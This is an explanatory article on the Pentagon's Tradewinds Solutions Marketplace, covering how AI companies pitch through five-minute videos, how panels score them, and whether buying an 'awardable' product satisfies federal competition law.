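# Tradewinds: how the Pentagon buys AI from five-minute pitch videos

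## What Wired reported and what Tradewinds is

Tradewinds is a set of services that the US Department of Defense uses to find and buy artificial intelligence (AI), digital and data products. One of them, the Tradewinds Solutions Marketplace (the Marketplace), is an online collection of videos, each at most five minutes long, in which companies pitch their products to military buyers. Assessors judge each pitch, and a product that passes becomes "awardable", which means that a military office may negotiate a contract for it without holding a further competition. The status alone brings the company no money. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which the department renamed the Super Intelligence Office in November 2026, sponsors the program.

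In October 2026 the magazine Wired reported on Tradewinds and named OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, three of the leading developers of AI models, among its participants. The program was already public. CDAO opened the Marketplace in November 2022 and describes it on its *Tradewinds* page as a repository of "post-competition, readily-awardable pitch videos". "Post-competition" means that the Pentagon treats a product in the collection as having already met the legal requirement to compete. Shortly before the Marketplace's first anniversary, one of the people running it told Federal News Network, a news outlet for government employees, that the format was like a slightly gentler version of *Shark Tank*, the television show in which entrepreneurs pitch to investors. That person roughly estimated that the team had assessed close to 400 videos and accepted a little over 150.

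The program's rules and purpose were on record years before Wired wrote about it, but the names of the companies are harder to find. CDAO's public page lists no vendors, and companies with an account on the Tradewinds website can submit a video but can't watch anyone else's. Only people with a government or military email address can browse the collection. Outsiders therefore learn who is in it mainly when a company advertises its awardable status or a journalist finds out.

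The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, argues more broadly that the Pentagon has expanded its use of AI with minimal transparency, even about basic facts such as which types of system the military is adopting and how safe and effective they are. Tradewinds fits that description only in part, because anyone can read the terms on which a company enters the Marketplace but cannot see what the company then tells the military about its product.

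### How the military ordinarily buys

Comparing a five-minute video with the usual procedure helps explain its appeal. Suppose an Air Force maintenance office wants software to sort and summarize repair reports.

The office's staff first write a requirement, which states what the software must do, how many people will use it and which networks it must run on. They look at what the market offers, estimate a price and find the money. Then a contracting officer, who has the legal authority to commit the government to a contract, publishes a solicitation. For a sizable purchase, this is usually a request for proposals, which describes the work, sets out the contract terms and lists the factors the government will use to compare bidders.

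Companies respond with written proposals. A full proposal often has separate volumes on the technical approach, the price and the company's record on earlier contracts, and larger contractors keep specialists on staff to write them. A team of evaluators then measures each proposal against the published factors and cannot add new ones partway through. The team can open discussions with the stronger bidders and ask them for revised offers. A senior official then picks the winner, and the contracting officer signs the contract.

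A losing bidder can still protest to the agency itself, to the Court of Federal Claims or to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the investigative arm of Congress. A prompt protest to the GAO generally stops work on the new contract until the GAO decides the case, which the law gives it 100 days to do.

Most of these steps come from the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the common rulebook for federal agencies' purchases. The Pentagon adds its own supplement, the DFARS. Both are based on statutes, most importantly the Competition in Contracting Act of 1984, which makes open competition the default for government contracts and allows only listed exceptions.

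Each step has a reason. Published factors make it harder for an official to favor a friend, and the right to protest gives losing bidders a way to enforce the rules. But for a software company the process is slow and expensive, for reasons that have little to do with the quality of its product. The company must write a long proposal with no assurance of a sale. If it has never sold to the government, the rules forbid evaluators from marking it down for having no record, but they can't give it credit either. By the time the contract is awarded, the version of the software in the proposal may be out of date.

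The budget cycle also delays purchases. In a primer for startups that want to sell to the Pentagon, the venture capital firm a16z describes the budget as central to the problem. The military plans its spending through a multi-year process of planning, programming, budgeting and execution, and updates a rolling five-year spending plan once a year. An office that discovers a useful product this spring may have no money set aside for it until a later budget. a16z invests in defense companies and would benefit from faster purchasing, but its account of the budget cycle is conventional.

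### Other transactions

Congress lets the Pentagon use "other transactions", which are legally binding agreements for research, prototypes, or production that follows a successful prototype. The name comes from the statute, which permits "transactions" other than contracts, grants and cooperative agreements. Because these agreements are not procurement contracts, most of the FAR does not apply to them, and the two sides can negotiate terms that a standard contract would fix in advance, such as those on intellectual property and accounting.

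To use this freedom for a prototype, the Pentagon generally has to meet one of four conditions: a significant role for a company that does little traditional defense business, a team made up entirely of small businesses or nonprofit research institutions, a private contribution of at least a third of the cost, or a senior official's written finding that exceptional circumstances justify the deal. If the Pentagon chose the prototype's maker competitively and the prototype succeeds, it can sign a production agreement with the same company without holding a second competition. Buyers therefore care a great deal about whether the law counts the selection of a video as competitive.

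### What the Marketplace rearranges

Companies usually respond to a need that a buyer has already stated, but the Marketplace lets them offer products before any particular office has asked for anything. In its notice of the current rules, CDAO (2026) describes a "long-term, open call solicitation" for hardware, software and services in AI, data and digital technology. The call is worded generally and covers products that meet requirements, close capability gaps or offer some technological advance.

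In the Air Force example, a vendor might have made a video of its summarizing tool, and assessors might have approved the video, a year before the maintenance office knew it wanted such a tool. The office would search the collection, watch a few videos and approach the vendor, without having to publish its own request, wait for proposals and score them. It would still have to define its requirement, agree on a price and sign a contract or other agreement.

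The office would also still have to find the money. The delay that a16z describes comes from budgeting, so choosing a vendor faster doesn't shorten it. The Marketplace saves the most time for an office that already has funds and needs only a quick, lawful way to spend them.

Video pitches save companies work at the start of the process. The speaker on Federal News Network presented the video as a replacement for technical proposals, white papers and "quad charts", the one-page, four-panel slides on which defense suppliers summarize their ideas. On this view, commercial software firms already know how to make a product pitch. That is a reasonable argument for making it easier to apply, but it leaves open how much a government buyer loses by giving up the longer documents. The Brennan Center argues in its report that the military must test and check a new technology enough to know that it is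 safe and effective before relying on it. Video pitches are compatible with that requirement if the military does this work after watching them.

### From a pitch day to a standing marketplace

The Pentagon was inviting AI startups to pitch before Tradewinds existed. The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which the department set up in 2018 to speed the military's adoption of AI, held a pitch day in the spring of 2019. The National Security Innovation Network, a Pentagon body that worked with startups and universities, wrote an account of the event (NSIN, 2019). In it, the center's director, Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, described many of the companies as trying to navigate "the labyrinth called the Department of Defense". He saw the day as the beginning of a conversation and did not think anyone had come expecting to sign a contract.

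In 2019, a good pitch might win a company a second meeting. The main change since then is that after a good pitch in the Marketplace, a buyer can go straight to negotiation.

The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center started the purchasing initiative in 2021 as Tradewind, a spelling that still appears in official notices. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, the Pentagon merged the center with other organizations in late 2021 to form CDAO. The new office took over Tradewinds and launched the Marketplace, its video collection, in November 2022. In its review of fiscal year 2024, the Tradewinds team still called the program an "experiment" but said it was exceeding all expectations.

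CDAO runs the Marketplace with the Applied Research Institute (ARI), a nonprofit in Indiana that serves as its "marketplace manager." CDAO and ARI issue the open call together. A private manager can organize submissions and maintain the collection, but only government officials can commit the government to buy anything.

CDAO often changes the announcement, the public document that sets the Marketplace's rules. Version 9.4 of the *Tradewinds Solutions Marketplace Announcement* (2025) took effect on September 1, 2025 and was due to run through May 31, 2026, but CDAO replaced it with revision 10.0, which governs every submission from May 1, 2026. The summary in the newer notice is close to the older one, but CDAO now asks for "solutions" instead of "new and novel technology solutions" and adds experimentation to the activities they might support. CDAO also warned companies that it had updated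 several areas of the full document, so a company that prepared its video under version 9.4 could not assume that the old instructions still applied.

### The Marketplace and the rest of Tradewinds

CDAO uses the name "Tradewinds" for more than the program's video collection, though news coverage can easily confuse the two. Besides the Marketplace, Tradewinds includes a network where companies and universities can meet government buyers, ordering arrangements that different parts of the department can use themselves, and teaching material on how to buy AI. It also includes a collection of AI tools for procurement staff, called the AI Acquisition Playground.

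Tradewinds also has an online portal, described in CDAO's presentation *Working with Small Businesses*. Government staff can use the portal to scout for technology, issue requests for information, or solicit and evaluate proposals for other transactions. Companies can publish a profile of what they do, join communities, submit pitch videos and enter "challenges", in which the government describes a problem and asks for solutions.

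A company can therefore take part in Tradewinds by simply having a profile on the portal, by answering a challenge, or by having an awardable product that any military office can move to buy, but none of these amounts to a sale. The distinction matters for the three companies that Wired named because all of them had much larger dealings with the Pentagon, under contracts that The Intercept (2026) has examined alongside a similar one with xAI, Elon Musk's AI company.

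A company's name in a Pentagon program is poor evidence that soldiers are using its software. In the same month as Wired's report, for example, the BBC learned that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools after blacklisting the company, according to *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), a republication of the BBC story by the Guatemalan newspaper Prensa Libre.

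### The office's new name

In August 2025, after CDAO had launched the Marketplace, Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg placed the office under the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering. He presented the move as a way to carry out the White House's plan for faster adoption of AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025). The following month the department took on a second title, the Department of War, which is why recent Marketplace documents use the abbreviation "DoW".

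The Department of War renamed CDAO the Super Intelligence Office on November 13, 2026, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). The change followed a September 2026 executive order in which President Trump told federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". It is the same office with the same programs, and the new name does not imply a technical breakthrough. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, points out that researchers generally reserve "superintelligence" for hypothetical future systems that surpass human abilities, and that the order does not change existing AI regulation.

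When the department announced the new name, it promised that existing programs, "industry solicitations and defense partnerships will continue uninterrupted under the new banner", according to the text reposted by Soldier Systems (2026), a military equipment site. The department did not mention Tradewinds by name, but the Marketplace is based on an open industry solicitation, so the promise covers it on any ordinary reading. The new name therefore gives companies with a video in the Marketplace no reason to think that their awardable products have lost that status.

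The move has made the office harder for outsiders to follow. The department said it had gathered all the office's public resources and "acquisition pathways" on a new website, SI.mil. Vincent found that the redesigned site lists only two officials, the office's head, Cameron Stanley, and his principal deputy, Andy Mapes, while earlier versions had named more. Pentagon spokespeople would not tell her who was running the Maven Smart System, the military's main AI platform for command and intelligence, or how the office is now organized. Her questions were not about Tradewinds, but a company trying to find out who at the Pentagon is now responsible for the Marketplace has less information than it had a few months earlier.

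## How a pitch video is submitted and judged

To offer a product through the Marketplace, a company uploads a video and fills in a form. About a month later it learns whether the product is "awardable" or "non-awardable". Tradewinds plans to take submissions under the current announcement, revision 10.0, until May 31, 2027.

Revision 10.0 kept the main parts of the earlier process. A CDAO division used the revision in May and June 2026 to collect pitches for data-labeling services. Its instructions, in Tradewinds' *TSM Special Topic* (2026), include the same four required topics, a scoring guide in the same appendix and the same two possible results. Tradewinds' *Frequently Asked Questions* gives the same monthly deadline and five-minute limit. Finer details, such as the scoring weights and the makeup of the panel, come from version 9.4, and CDAO may have adjusted some since.

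### Who may submit and what they may show

Almost anyone can apply. CDAO accepts videos from US companies of any size, including those that have never worked for the military, and from universities, nonprofits and individuals. Tradewinds also admits foreign institutions and companies that comply with export law, which under version 9.4 means both US law and their own country's. Applicants don't have to be in SAM.gov, the government's registry of suppliers, and those without a registration number enter "NA". Applicants pay for their own videos, whatever the result.

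CDAO requires everything in the video and the form to be unclassified. Companies must also leave out proprietary information, export-controlled technical details, and "controlled unclassified information", the government's label for sensitive but not secret material. They can put a copyright notice on the video, but not confidentiality warnings. CDAO also tells them not to disclose prices they keep private.

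These limits allow the video to circulate among government users and let experts from outside government help judge it. The company still owns the video and can have it taken down, but gives the government a license to share it internally, transcribe it and use it in training. But a company with a product for classified work has to describe it in general terms, and the assessors see only what the company is willing to show people who may work for its competitors.

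CDAO will not assess a video longer than five minutes, and says that running over is the main reason it rejects submissions. The seven top-scoring videos in Tradewinds' *Exemplar Submissions* use nearly all of that time, running from 4 minutes 44 seconds to exactly 5 minutes.

### The four required elements

Each video presents one product and must cover four topics. Assessors rate each topic as marginal, acceptable, good or outstanding, using a published scoring guide, or rubric. In version 9.4 the topics carry these weights:

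| Element | Weight | Typical of a "marginal" rating | Typical of an "outstanding" rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defining the problem | 15% | Unclear scope and no sense of scale | A precise account of the problem and of how widely the military feels it |
| Accelerating the mission | 40% | Little description of the product, or no technical reasoning | A convincing explanation with cited data and a sound plan for technical risks |
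| Advancing the state of the art | 35% | Nothing new, and no real discussion of alternatives | Convincing novelty and a persuasive comparison with alternatives |
| Business model | 10% | A missing or confusing account of how the company sells | A clear pricing structure and strong evidence of demand, such as paying customers |

The company whose tool sorts and summarizes Air Force repair reports might define the problem by explaining that mechanics write thousands of free-text reports that nobody has time to read together, so a recurring fault can go unnoticed. CDAO wants to know whether a problem is specific to one program or common across the department, and the highest rating goes to videos that convey a broad impact. It would help to mention that the Army and Navy write repair reports too.

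In the "Accelerating the mission" part, the company has to explain how its tool works and why its method should solve the problem, with data to support the argument. It must also identify anything the tool depends on. If the tool runs on another firm's language model, for example, the company should say so and explain how it would manage the risk. A company with a mature product includes a demonstration or, for a service, a case study. A company with an early-stage product describes how it would finish developing it.

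Under "advancing the state of the art", the company compares its product with what the military uses now, names its current customers, and explains why other solutions are worse. A new use of an existing technology counts as an advance, so a summarizing tool that insurers have used for years could still score well if nobody has applied it to aircraft repair. Novelty still matters under revision 10.0 in at least some cases, since submissions to the 2026 data-labeling call had to be "scalable and novel".

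For the business model, the company explains how it charges, such as an annual license or a fixed price for a service, and offers some evidence that customers will pay. It can quote prices only if they are already public.

A company that divided its five minutes according to the weights would spend 45 seconds on the problem, two minutes on the product, a minute and 45 seconds on what is new, and 30 seconds on the business model. CDAO doesn't require that division, but it shows how little time a company has for each claim. In the two minutes on the product, the company has to describe the tool, justify the method, cite its data, discuss risks and give a demonstration.

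### The focus areas

A product must also fit at least one of CDAO's "strategic focus areas" (fifteen in version 9.4). Several concern administration and upkeep, such as streamlining business processes, predicting when parts will fail and training staff. Others are much closer to combat. "Enhancing Lethality" covers products that make existing weapons systems or personnel more lethal, as well as new systems for that purpose. "Increasing autonomy and mobility" covers products that reduce the human input and decision-making involved in running military equipment. Another area covers tools that support AI development, including adversarial testing, and a "blue sky" area covers novel uses that fit nowhere else.

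"Frontier Artificial Intelligence Solutions" is the natural home for the most advanced models. CDAO opened it on May 1, 2025. Tradewinds' *Frontier AI Strategic Focus Area* defines a frontier model as a general-purpose system "near the cutting-edge of performance" on widely accepted public benchmarks or similar assessments. CDAO wanted four kinds of product:

- platforms that give staff across the department general access to such models
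- applications for particular military or administrative tasks
- supporting tools, such as benchmarks, monitoring software and controls on what goes into and comes out of a model
- specialized computing equipment

CDAO expected to award about $50 million through this area in fiscal year 2025, spread over several contracts. It also considered products that were already in the Marketplace, so their makers did not have to apply again.

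A frontier developer's product can appear under another heading, though. Tradewinds' *TSM Awardable Companies*, a public list on the program's website, puts "Google AI for Cyber Operations", from Google Public Sector, under "Assuring Cybersecurity". The list gives the company, product title and focus area for each entry, so outsiders can learn some of the names without waiting for a press release. It may be incomplete, because CDAO leaves out companies that ask in writing not to appear.

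CDAO also changes the focus areas over time. The list includes "Advancing the modernization of digital infrastructure", which was not an option in version 9.4.

The area a company chooses does not affect its result. CDAO uses the areas as labels to help buyers search, and it advises companies that are unsure to choose "blue sky". Assessors do consider how well the product serves one of the areas, as part of "accelerating the mission". They apply the same four criteria, with the same weights, to products in every area, including those meant to make weapons deadlier and those that fill in travel forms.

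### What the form collects but the panel does not assess

Many questions on the form that goes with the video don't count toward the result. One is about the product's "technology readiness level", which rates its maturity on a nine-point scale. At level 1, researchers have only observed the basic principles behind a technology, and by level 9 the finished system has worked in real missions. CDAO collects the level so that buyers can tell what kind of work the company wants funded.

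Companies also report whether they hold a facility clearance, which a firm needs for classified work, and whether they are under foreign ownership, control or influence. They list any authority to operate, the formal permission to run a piece of software on a government network, and any approvals under the government's cloud security programs. The panel does not assess this information or the written summary of up to 1,500 characters, where companies can mention certifications and existing contracts.

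A product can therefore become awardable before it has permission to run on any military network. That is reasonable for a program meant to attract newcomers, since a startup may have no reason to seek permission until it has a military customer. But the lack of permission can matter later. For contracts in the frontier area, CDAO said it might prefer companies whose products were already running on government networks or had equivalent permission.

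### One video, two possible timetables

Suppose the repair-report company uploads its video on Friday, June 12, 2026. The Tradewinds team first checks the submission for compliance, which it tries to do within one business day. It confirms that the video plays, is audible, has legible charts, and covers all four topics, and that the form is complete. It also looks up the company's size in SAM.gov where possible.

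On Monday the company learns that its video is eight seconds too long. It cuts a sentence and uploads the video again on Wednesday. This still counts as a new submission because no panel has judged the product yet.

The June collection closes at noon Eastern time on June 30. Assessors review the videos in July, normally in the first two weeks, and companies should have their results by July 30. CDAO may take longer in months when it receives unusually many videos.

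If the company had uploaded the same video an hour after the June 30 deadline, the video would have gone into the July collection rather than being rejected. That collection closes at noon on July 31. Assessors would then have reviewed the video in August, with a result due by August 30, a month later than if the company had met the June deadline.

Uploading on the last morning is risky too. The compliance check may not come back before noon, and if the video turns out to be too long, the corrected version goes into the next month's collection.

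### Who decides

At least three people assess each video, including one each from government, industry and academia. Tradewinds chooses assessors whose expertise fits the product, including technical specialists and people who know how the military buys things. The assessors can contact the company if something in the video or form is unclear. They then write an assessment and recommend ratings to the Government Selecting Official, who makes the final decision.

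Using experts from industry risks conflicts of interest, so CDAO bars assessors from judging their own products or any in which they have a financial interest. Assessors must take government ethics training, sign nondisclosure agreements and certify that they understand the ban.

CDAO lets assessors judge their competitors' products. It considers this a smaller risk because the videos contain no proprietary information, several people assess each one, and no specific contract is at stake. It also monitors assessors' ratings for inconsistency. These precautions are sensible, but a rejected company can do little to check them. Tradewinds does not reveal who the assessors were, and a company that disputes its ratings has to go to the Government Selecting Official, who made the original decision.

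### A fixed standard, and what "awardable" means

The panel judges each video against the rubric, not against the other videos submitted that month. The published process includes no ranking or quota, so in principle every video in a month could pass, or none. CDAO asks assessors whether the product could plausibly support future needs, not whether it meets the needs of a particular office. Rival products come up mainly when the company explains why the alternatives are worse.

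The standard is fixed, but Version 9.4 doesn't include a pass mark. It gives the weights but doesn't convert the four ratings into points, so a company can't tell from the rubric whether "good" on every topic would be enough.

By September 2026, companies had submitted 4,509 products and 1,559 were awardable, according to Tradewinds. That is about 35 percent, close to the rough share the program's staff gave in 2023. This is only an approximate pass rate, because the 4,509 submissions may include repeated attempts and some products enter by routes that skip the panel. Even so, many products probably fail the assessment, at least at first.

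A product is "awardable" if a government official, advised by the panel, judges from the company's pitch that it has enough technical merit for the military to consider buying it. Nobody in government has to run the software first. Once a product is awardable, an office can negotiate with the company for research, a prototype, an experimental purchase or full production.

The status applies only to the product in the video, so a company with three products needs three videos. Companies can't edit a video after submitting it. To show new features, a company has to make another video and go through the assessment again, though it can leave the old one up in the meantime. AI products often change within months, so a buyer may be watching a pitch for a version that the company has already replaced.

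### Feedback and second attempts

Every company receives its ratings and the assessors' comments, whether or not its product passes. A company that fails also gets suggestions for improving the video. It can then book a session with ARI, the nonprofit that manages the Marketplace, during weekly office hours called "Real People Time". ARI helps the company plan a new video that is more likely to pass. The company can resubmit in any later month, as often as it likes, while the announcement is open.

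To help companies before they apply, Tradewinds publishes a checklist and holds monthly question sessions of about half an hour, with recordings in its *Marketplace Minute*.

This help is useful to a small firm that has never sold to the military. It also means that the same product can fail in June and pass in September because the company has learned to explain it better, so a rejection is weak evidence that a product is bad. Bonnie Evangelista, who led Tradewinds' day-to-day work in 2023, told Federal News Network that many applicants failed because they sent the sort of pitch they might have used elsewhere and didn't address the program's specific questions.

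### Why the Pentagon chose video

Evangelista argued mainly that video makes it easier for newcomers to apply. She wanted to get away from what she called the "industry of proposal writing". A startup can film a product pitch on a phone. A Tradewinds presentation quoted one vendor that won an award after making a video, which said the video took some time and effort but was a comparatively light burden. That view may not be representative, since the vendor had won and Tradewinds chose the quotation.

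She also thought video was easier on buyers. An official can watch five or six pitches in about half an hour, while reading as many technical proposals takes much longer. When the interviewer asked why companies couldn't just make a video call, she again stressed how easy a short recording is to watch. Although she didn't mention it, any number of offices can also watch a recording without taking up more of the company's time.

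The rubric gives no marks for production quality, though assessors may still favor slick videos. Evangelista said that submissions ranged from phone recordings with some text added to professional films, and that most of the comments she heard were about the content. She said the important things were answering the questions and convincing the government that the company wasn't selling "vaporware", meaning software that doesn't really exist.

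But presentation does count. Tradewinds says its reviewers consider clarity of communication, and for some topics the difference between "good" and "outstanding" is partly how persuasively the company makes its case. A company doesn't need proposal writers to submit a video, but it helps to have someone who can explain a technical product well in five minutes.

### Special topics

A military office with a specific problem can ask for videos about it through a "special topic". The office adds its own requirements to the usual four elements and sets its own deadline. It also had to find expert assessors and provide an official to make the final decisions, according to the handbook for government buyers (Tradewinds, 2024). At the time, Tradewinds offered the process free so that offices could try the Marketplace.

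In May 2026, the Navy used a special topic to look for a central "hub" for technical information about its ships' combat systems. That information was scattered among suppliers, much of it in PDF files. Companies had until noon on May 31 to submit videos. The videos had to explain, among other things, how the hub would control who could see which data and how it could run on both unclassified and secret cloud systems. The Navy also used the "business model" element to ask about data quality and automated reports, which have little to do with how a company makes money.

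For the Navy, an awardable video was only the first stage. The video reduced the amount of writing at the start, but the Navy could then ask some or all of the successful companies for white papers. After evaluating those, it could negotiate with its preferred candidates and perhaps award a prototype agreement. It could also stop without choosing anyone.

The CDAO division that wanted data-labeling services had already described the problem, so it advised companies to spend very little of their video on it. Instead, they were to show that their labels could help train autonomous systems and explain how the service would run on a secure government network. The division collected videos until June 9 and planned to finish judging them by July 7.

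Special topics don't have to involve AI. Tradewinds earlier asked for ways to produce electricity and green hydrogen from geothermal energy.

### Two routes that skip the panel

Some products enter the Marketplace without a panel judging their videos, because the government selected them in an earlier competition. Tradewinds keeps these products in two separate collections, which it calls "aisles".

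One is for work from the Small Business Innovation Research and Small Business Technology Transfer programs, through which federal agencies fund research by small firms. The programs have an early research phase, a development phase and a third phase in which an agency can buy follow-on work without another competition. A firm submits the usual video and form along with details of its earlier award, including the award number, agency and topic number. A company that has since acquired the rights to the work can also apply.

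The other aisle is for finished prototypes that already qualify for a follow-on production agreement. They must come from successful projects that the Pentagon awarded competitively as other transactions, and the company uploads a document from the sponsoring agency as proof.

In both cases ARI checks that the submission is complete and follows the rules, usually within three business days, and then adds the video to the Marketplace. The five-minute limit and the four required topics still apply, but nobody scores the answers. A buyer who finds a product in one of the aisles therefore has to judge its merit from the original competition and, for a prototype, from the project's results as well.

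## Whether buying from a video is buying without competition

Companies sell through Tradewinds without a traditional tender, since a military office can negotiate with the maker of an awardable product without negotiating with anyone else. The Pentagon says the panel's assessment of the video was the competition.

Federal law gives that answer considerable support. But Congress accepts several different procedures as "competitive", and the one the Marketplace relies on doesn't require anyone to compare one company's product or price with another's.

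### The Pentagon's argument

The argument has four steps:

1. The call for videos is public and open to almost anyone.
2. Experts assess every eligible video against the same published criteria.
3. Federal law accepts a public call followed by an expert review as a competitive procedure.
4. A buyer who chooses an awardable product is therefore finishing a competitive purchase and may negotiate with that one company.

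The published rules bear out the first two steps, apart from the two aisles, whose products went through an earlier competition instead.

The legal step is harder to check. In version 9.4 of the announcement, CDAO says its procedures "conform to the competition requirements" of three statutes and two parts of the procurement regulations. Tradewinds still advertises its products as "satisfying federal competition requirements from the start".

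CDAO treats the assessment as a substitute for competition over a contract, but it also defends letting assessors judge their competitors' products, partly on the ground that no specific contract is at stake. Both positions may be lawful, but they are in tension. If so little depends on the assessment that a competitor can safely take part in it, it is a weak substitute for that competition.

### What the cited laws require

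The five authorities cover different kinds of purchase. "USC" is the US Code, the collected federal statutes. Its title 10 deals with the armed forces.

| Authority | What it covers | Rule on competition |
|---|---|---|
| 10 USC 3458 | Commercial products and services, and some items already developed for government use | A general call plus an expert review counts as competitive |
| DFARS Subpart 212.70 | The Pentagon's rules for contracts under section 3458 | Follows section 3458 |
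| 10 USC 4022 | Prototypes, and production after a successful prototype | Competitive procedures "to the maximum extent practicable" |
| 10 USC 4021 | Research agreements other than ordinary contracts and grants | None of its own |
| FAR and DFARS Part 35 | Research and development contracts | A broad public announcement plus peer or scientific review can count as competitive |

The strongest support for the Pentagon's case is section 3458 of title 10 of the U.S. Code. It allows the military to buy innovative commercial products and services through a "competitive selection of proposals" that follows a general solicitation and a peer, technical or operational review. Congress specified that this procedure counts as competitive for the purposes of chapter 221, which contains the general duty to compete.

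Procurement lawyers call this kind of invitation a "commercial solutions opening". In *An Offeror's Legal Guide to Commercial Solutions Openings*, Burkhart, McAdams and Beard (2026) explain that the government describes a problem and asks companies for solutions, without specifying the product it wants. The Marketplace is unusually broad because its focus areas are whole fields of activity, such as cybersecurity or maintenance.

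Research contracts give the Pentagon a good precedent for calling its video review a "competitive selection," even though the panel is free to pass every video or none. Agencies have long invited research ideas through broad announcements, and the traditional FAR rule did not require evaluators to compare the proposals with each other, because the proposals did not answer a common statement of work. Congress used very similar language in section 3458, so it probably meant to accept the same one-at-a-time review for commercial products. A pitch video still isn't much of a proposal, since the company names no private price and doesn't offer to do any particular work.

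Prototype purchases fall under section 4022, the U.S. Code's *Authority of the Department of Defense to Carry Out Certain Prototype Projects*. The law requires competitive procedures as far as practicable but does not define them, so the Pentagon can decide that a public call and an expert panel are enough. Its broad definition of a prototype includes trials of commercial technology for military purposes and tests of business processes. The Air Force could therefore buy a trial of the repair-report tool as a prototype even if insurers had used the same software for years.

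CDAO gains little by citing section 4021 to show that video assessments meet competition requirements, because that section of the U.S. Code, titled *Research projects*, doesn't require competition. Its main conditions are that the research should not duplicate existing Pentagon work and that, where practicable, the government should not pay more than the other parties do. Its confidentiality rule even covers information that companies submit in "a competitive or noncompetitive process".

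The research rules in Part 35 are narrower. A related law, section 4004 of the U.S. Code (*Contract authority for development and demonstration of initial or additional prototype units*), lets a contract that began with a general research call include an option for some early production, but caps that option at two years and $100 million in 2017 dollars. If the option is for delivering items, the military may order only as many as it needs while it holds a competition for the next contract. On this route, an open call is enough to start research, but Congress expects a new competition before large-scale production, which it does not expect for prototype agreements under section 4022.

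### What changed in 2025 and 2026

In December 2025, Congress loosened section 3458 in the annual defense policy act by deleting the word "innovative" and its definition. Until then, the law covered only products that were a new technology or a new use of an existing one, according to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code record. CDAO had built that test into version 9.4, which based much of the score on novelty. In May 2026, CDAO dropped "new and novel" from its description of what it was looking for. CDAO gave no reason in its notice, but the change fits the amended law.

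Congress also removed a check on large purchases. Before the amendment, a senior acquisition official had to determine in writing that a deal above $100 million would effectively meet the military's needs. Now the Pentagon only has to notify the congressional defense committees within 45 days after awarding such a contract. The notice must identify the contractor, the amount, the product and the need it meets.

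A third change to the section allows a follow-on production contract, including one with a single company, for anything the military first acquired through an open call. Burkhart and colleagues read the new wording as permission to skip the prototype and go straight from an open call to production under an other transaction. They may be right, but the wording leaves room for doubt because Congress took the meaning of "follow-on production" from section 4022, where it means carrying forward the results of "a successfully completed prototype project". A company that lost a large production deal could argue that a prototype was required first.

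Congress and the Pentagon's leaders both want more purchasing of this kind, so the Marketplace does not depend on one office's bold reading of the rules. In 2023, Congress told the Pentagon to use section 3458 at least four times a year until September 2027 for the needs of its regional commands. In March 2025, a department memorandum made commercial solutions openings and other transactions the default for programs on the Pentagon's software purchasing track. In November 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed staff to prefer streamlined calls for commercial products generally.

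The administration also began rewriting the FAR in 2025, and agencies have adopted the new text in stages. A contracting officer should therefore check the current regulations rather than rely on the part numbers in version 9.4. The rewrite poses little threat to the Marketplace's central legal claim, because it rests mainly on section 3458, which only Congress can change.

### Open entry, comparison and price

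In a competitive purchase, people usually expect that any capable company can enter, that the buyer compares the rivals, and that the rivals have a reason to keep their prices down. The Marketplace is strong on entry and weak on the other two.

Entry is easier than in most traditional tenders. But the company's video joins a collection, and the company has no right to be told when an office with money to spend starts looking for a product like its own. In a traditional tender, every interested company can learn from the published request that a sale is coming.

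Comparison is optional, though CDAO presents it as one of the Marketplace's uses. The panel learns about rival products mainly from the pitching company, which has a clear incentive to describe them unfavorably.

Special topics make comparison easier because all the companies respond to the same problem, but the buyer can still choose which companies to negotiate with. In the Navy's call for a combat-system data hub, CDAO's *Digital Engineering and Data Management Hub for Integrated Combat Systems* (2026), the government reserved the right to negotiate with "one, some, all or none" of the companies whose videos passed, so it could go directly to one without comparing the rest.

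The Marketplace does least to encourage competition on price. Companies may quote only prices that are already public, so the panel cannot assess whether a product is good value. The usual justification, which the law firm Wiley gave in the client newsletter article *Defense Department’s Updated Procurement Process Allows Quicker Access to Private Sector AI* (2023), is that the price depends on the scope of the final work, which nobody knows when the company makes its video. That is a good reason not to demand a firm price at the start, but it doesn't justify failing to ask two or three companies for quotes once the scope is clear.

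Section 3458 offers some protection by requiring fixed-price contracts, which stop a company from passing ordinary cost overruns on to the government. But a fixed price can still be too high. If a company sells the same software to thousands of businesses at a published rate, the buyer can check the offer against that rate. A tool adapted for one military task may have no market price, and then a rival's quote would be the buyer's most useful evidence of whether the offer is fair.

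An Army call from February 2026 for technology to detect and stop small drones shows that the same laws allow closer attention to price. According to Burkhart and colleagues, companies first send a written brief of up to five pages that includes a rough price. The Army can invite the promising ones to present, with pricing, and then to submit a full proposal with a separate price volume. It checks whether that price is "fair and reasonable". The Army can skip stages when a need is urgent, so these price checks aren't guaranteed either. But normally a company has to discuss price three times before it gets a contract, whereas a Marketplace company may not discuss it until the buyer has settled on its product.

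By Tradewinds' own count, contracts through the Marketplace had reached $5.41 billion by September 2026, so even slightly inflated prices would cost a lot of money.

### One buyer and ten similar videos

Suppose ten companies have awardable tools for summarizing repair reports. The head of the Air Force maintenance office watches only the video a colleague recommended, likes the product and arranges a $2 million contract with that company.

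Under the Pentagon's argument, her purchase was competitive. All ten companies answered a public call and met the same standard, and version 9.4 does not require her to watch a set number of videos. The other nine companies competed for a place in the collection, but they had no chance to compete for her contract and may never learn that it existed.

Buying from a video can be criticized as a "sole-source" purchase, in which the government negotiates a contract with one company without competition. Wiley's lawyers regard the arrangement as an advantage because a buyer can go directly to the company she thinks will best solve her problem, without preparing the written justification that a sole-source contract requires.

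The Marketplace spares the maintenance chief some paperwork and also lets her make a purchase that she would have trouble justifying as an ordinary sole-source contract. The most common ground for such a contract is that only one responsible source can meet the need, and she could not honestly claim that when nine other companies offer much the same thing.

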